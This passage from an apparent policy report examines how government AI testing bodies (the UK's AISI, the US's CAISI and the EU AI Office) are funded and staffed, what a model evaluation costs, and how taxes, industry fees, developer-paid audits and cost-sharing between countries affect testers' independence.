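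Without a treaty, a regulator could still treat another country's test results as evidence, though not as automatic approval. It could ask for the code, settings and full transcripts, then repeat a random sample of the tests itself. If its scores matched the originals, it would have good reason to rely on the other results.

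## Who pays for monitoring and testing

Repeating even a sample of another country's tests takes staff and computing power, so the budgets of AISI, CAISI and the AI Office limit how much of this work each can do. Those budgets differ in size more than one might expect from the similar names.

### Budgets and staff

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which reports that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. DSIT (2025) plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26, and describes the new budget as enough to maintain current operations. With 2% annual inflation, £60 million in the final year would buy what £56.5 million buys in the first. The budget is about £600,000 a year for each of AISI's roughly 100 technical staff, far above any civil service salary, so much of the money must pay for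 computing, research grants and other staff.

CAISI has much less money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its 2026 budget at $11 million, while *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts it at $10 million. Gates and Szakal also report a request for $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding by 14%, and in June the House of Representatives' version of the budget gave the laboratories slightly less than the request did.

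The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff, who would monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Commission had requested the same number of new posts to supervise finished AI systems, a duty that the Digital Omnibus expanded, so the new staff will probably do little to help the office test models.

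Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit. The Commission's budget for the Omnibus posts averages about €109,000 per person a year, so 120 more people would cost roughly €13 million a year.

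Regulators may find it harder to hire staff than to fund the positions. EU pay scales cannot match what AI companies offer, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of the office's employees left for AISI, which the British government had freed from many of its usual hiring and spending rules.

The AI Office has too few staff to examine every risk. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

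### What one evaluation costs

None of the three bodies is known to have published the full cost of testing one model, and figures exist for only some parts of that cost.

| Cost | Known figure | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | About €109,000 a year for a new AI Office post | More models, longer tests |
| Computing | $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range | More attempts, higher token limits |
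| Test development | None | Models that outgrow the existing tests |
| Secure facilities | None | Classified material, and models without safeguards |

Paying five specialists on the AI Office's pay scale to work on one model for 20 business days would cost about €50,000. Private experts would charge more. A hundred runs of a test at $168 each would add $16,800, but other tests could cost far more.

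Poorly funded testers tend to make models look safer than they are, because a low token limit can hide what a model can do. This favours the developer even if the tester is honest. AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

The development cost per evaluation depends on how long a test stays useful. If an institute spends $1 million on a simulated network and tests 20 models on it, development adds $50,000 to the cost of each evaluation. If the fourth model solves the network easily and the institute has to build a harder one, development adds $250,000. Secure buildings are also mostly a fixed cost, which supports Liu's proposal to use research centres that already have them.

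### Taxes and industry fees

Governments can pay for this work in at least four ways, which differ in who can put pressure on the testers.

| Source of money | Who bears the cost | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers, including people who never use AI | Developers have no hold over the budget, but politicians do |
| Industry fees | Developers, and their customers through prices | A company cannot choose its examiner, but the agency may come to rely on the income |
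| Audits bought by the developer | The developer under audit | The auditor wants the next contract |
| Costs pooled between countries | Taxpayers in all of them | Each country relies on whichever one ran the test |

Taxes are a suitable way to pay for testing because a cyberattack planned with a chatbot's help can harm people who never use one. But politicians can attach their own aims to the money. According to Gates and Szakal, the purposes of CAISI's extra $17 million include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, "global adoption of American AI" and dominance over foreign competitors. The last two aims give readers another reason to doubt CAISI's results on Chinese models.

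Public budgeting is also slow. In June 2026, NIST was already preparing its request for the fiscal year that starts in October 2027, about 15 months later. It took less time than that for a model to solve AISI's hardest cyber range.

Regulators can charge fees, as the FDA does when a company applies to sell a medical device. In fiscal year 2026 the standard fee was about $26,000 for a 510(k) review and about $579,000 for the full approval that the riskiest devices need, with discounts for small firms. The fee is due whatever the FDA decides, and the company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator.

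Device makers still have some influence through the fees they pay, because Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA negotiates with manufacturers over terms such as how quickly staff complete reviews. This puts pressure on the FDA to work faster more than to reach a particular decision. The fees also pay mainly for work before a device goes on sale, so a similar scheme for AI could fund testing before release but leave too little money for monitoring afterward.

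The EU already charges some technology companies for their supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines pay an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has now put ChatGPT in the search engine category. The fee pays for supervision under that act, not for the AI Office's tests of models. Because the fee is capped at a share of profit, a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A fee with this cap would be a poor way to charge AI developers that spend more than they earn.

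If ten developers split AISI's £60 million equally, each would pay £6 million. That is about 0.002% of turnover for a company the size of Alphabet, but 30% for a start-up with a turnover of £20 million. A fee that rises with revenue would avoid this imbalance.

A fee works best where developers are legally required to submit their models. Charging developers who voluntarily share their models with AISI would give them a reason to stop.

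### Audits that developers buy

Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to pay a private, independent auditor to audit them every year from 2028. Annual audits can check how a company manages risk, but they happen too rarely to catch problems in each new model before launch.

The White House Accord of September 2026 asks for something similar without legal force. Crowell & Moring describe four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The auditor assesses whether the controls work, not how dangerous a model is. The four layers don't include reporting the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

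The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies that hire the auditors would help decide what the auditors look for. Crowell & Moring point out that competitors who set standards together may break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

The main conflict of interest is that an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. In 2000, for example, the energy company Enron paid its financial auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, requiring the lead partner to change every five years, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms.

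Few firms can test AI systems for the most serious dangers, so requiring developers to change auditors could leave them with no qualified one. The developer also controls the auditor's access to the model, whereas a financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance without relying on the client.

In autumn 2026 California passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. A public register of validated auditors would help hospitals and investors recognise audits by people without relevant skills. It would do less to reduce the financial pressure to please clients, because competent auditors still want to be hired again. Its effect on honesty would depend on whether the state checks auditors' work and removes those who approve bad practice. The risk of losing every client in California would be a strong reason for auditors to report a client's failings.

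A stronger remedy is to stop the company from choosing its auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

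Smoke is easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, and Gujarat had enough auditors to allow random assignment. A state could still copy the central fund. Developers would pay into it, and a public body would choose the auditor, set the fee and repeat part of the work. The developer would pay the same as under Illinois's law but could not hire or drop the auditor.

### Sharing the cost between countries

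Suppose five countries each want to test the same ten models, and testing one model costs $500,000. If each country tests every model, they spend $25 million in total. If each country tests two models and shares the results, they spend $5 million in total, or $1 million each, plus the cost of coordination. Sharing saves money as long as coordination costs less than $20 million.

The saving comes from removing repeated tests, but repeated tests also let testers find each other's mistakes. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of an error that hides a serious danger. If each of the ten models is tested once, there is a 65% chance that at least one result contains such an error. If two teams test each model independently, a danger stays hidden only if both make such an error, and the chance of this happening for at least one model falls to about 10%. Testing each model twice would cost $10 million,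 still less than half the original total.

A cheaper option is to repeat the tests of two models chosen at random, for $6 million in all. This would catch an isolated error only one time in five, but it would probably reveal a fault in the shared software, as long as the second team wrote its own version.

Countries that stop testing also lose staff who can judge whether a partner's result is plausible. They would then be even more exposed to a dispute like the one between the US and UK governments in autumn 2026.

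The Medical Device Single Audit Program, which covers five countries, has worked in a similar way since 2017. The manufacturer pays a private organisation for yearly audits in a three-year cycle. The programme therefore combines pooling with manufacturer-paid audits, but the regulators limit the conflict of interest by deciding which organisations may audit, setting the list of tasks, and assessing the auditors' work themselves. An auditor who finds a serious threat to public health must tell the regulators within five working days.

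Each country decides for itself how to use the audit and whether to allow a device onto the market. Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts it in place of routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when it suspects a problem.

The audit covers how a company designs, makes and monitors its devices, not whether a particular device works. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a joint audit of how a developer secures its model weights, supervises agents during tests, searches its logs and reports incidents. Countries could agree on that list more easily than on a pass mark for a dangerous ability. Each country would still have to test the models, but one auditor could check the developer's controls for every country.
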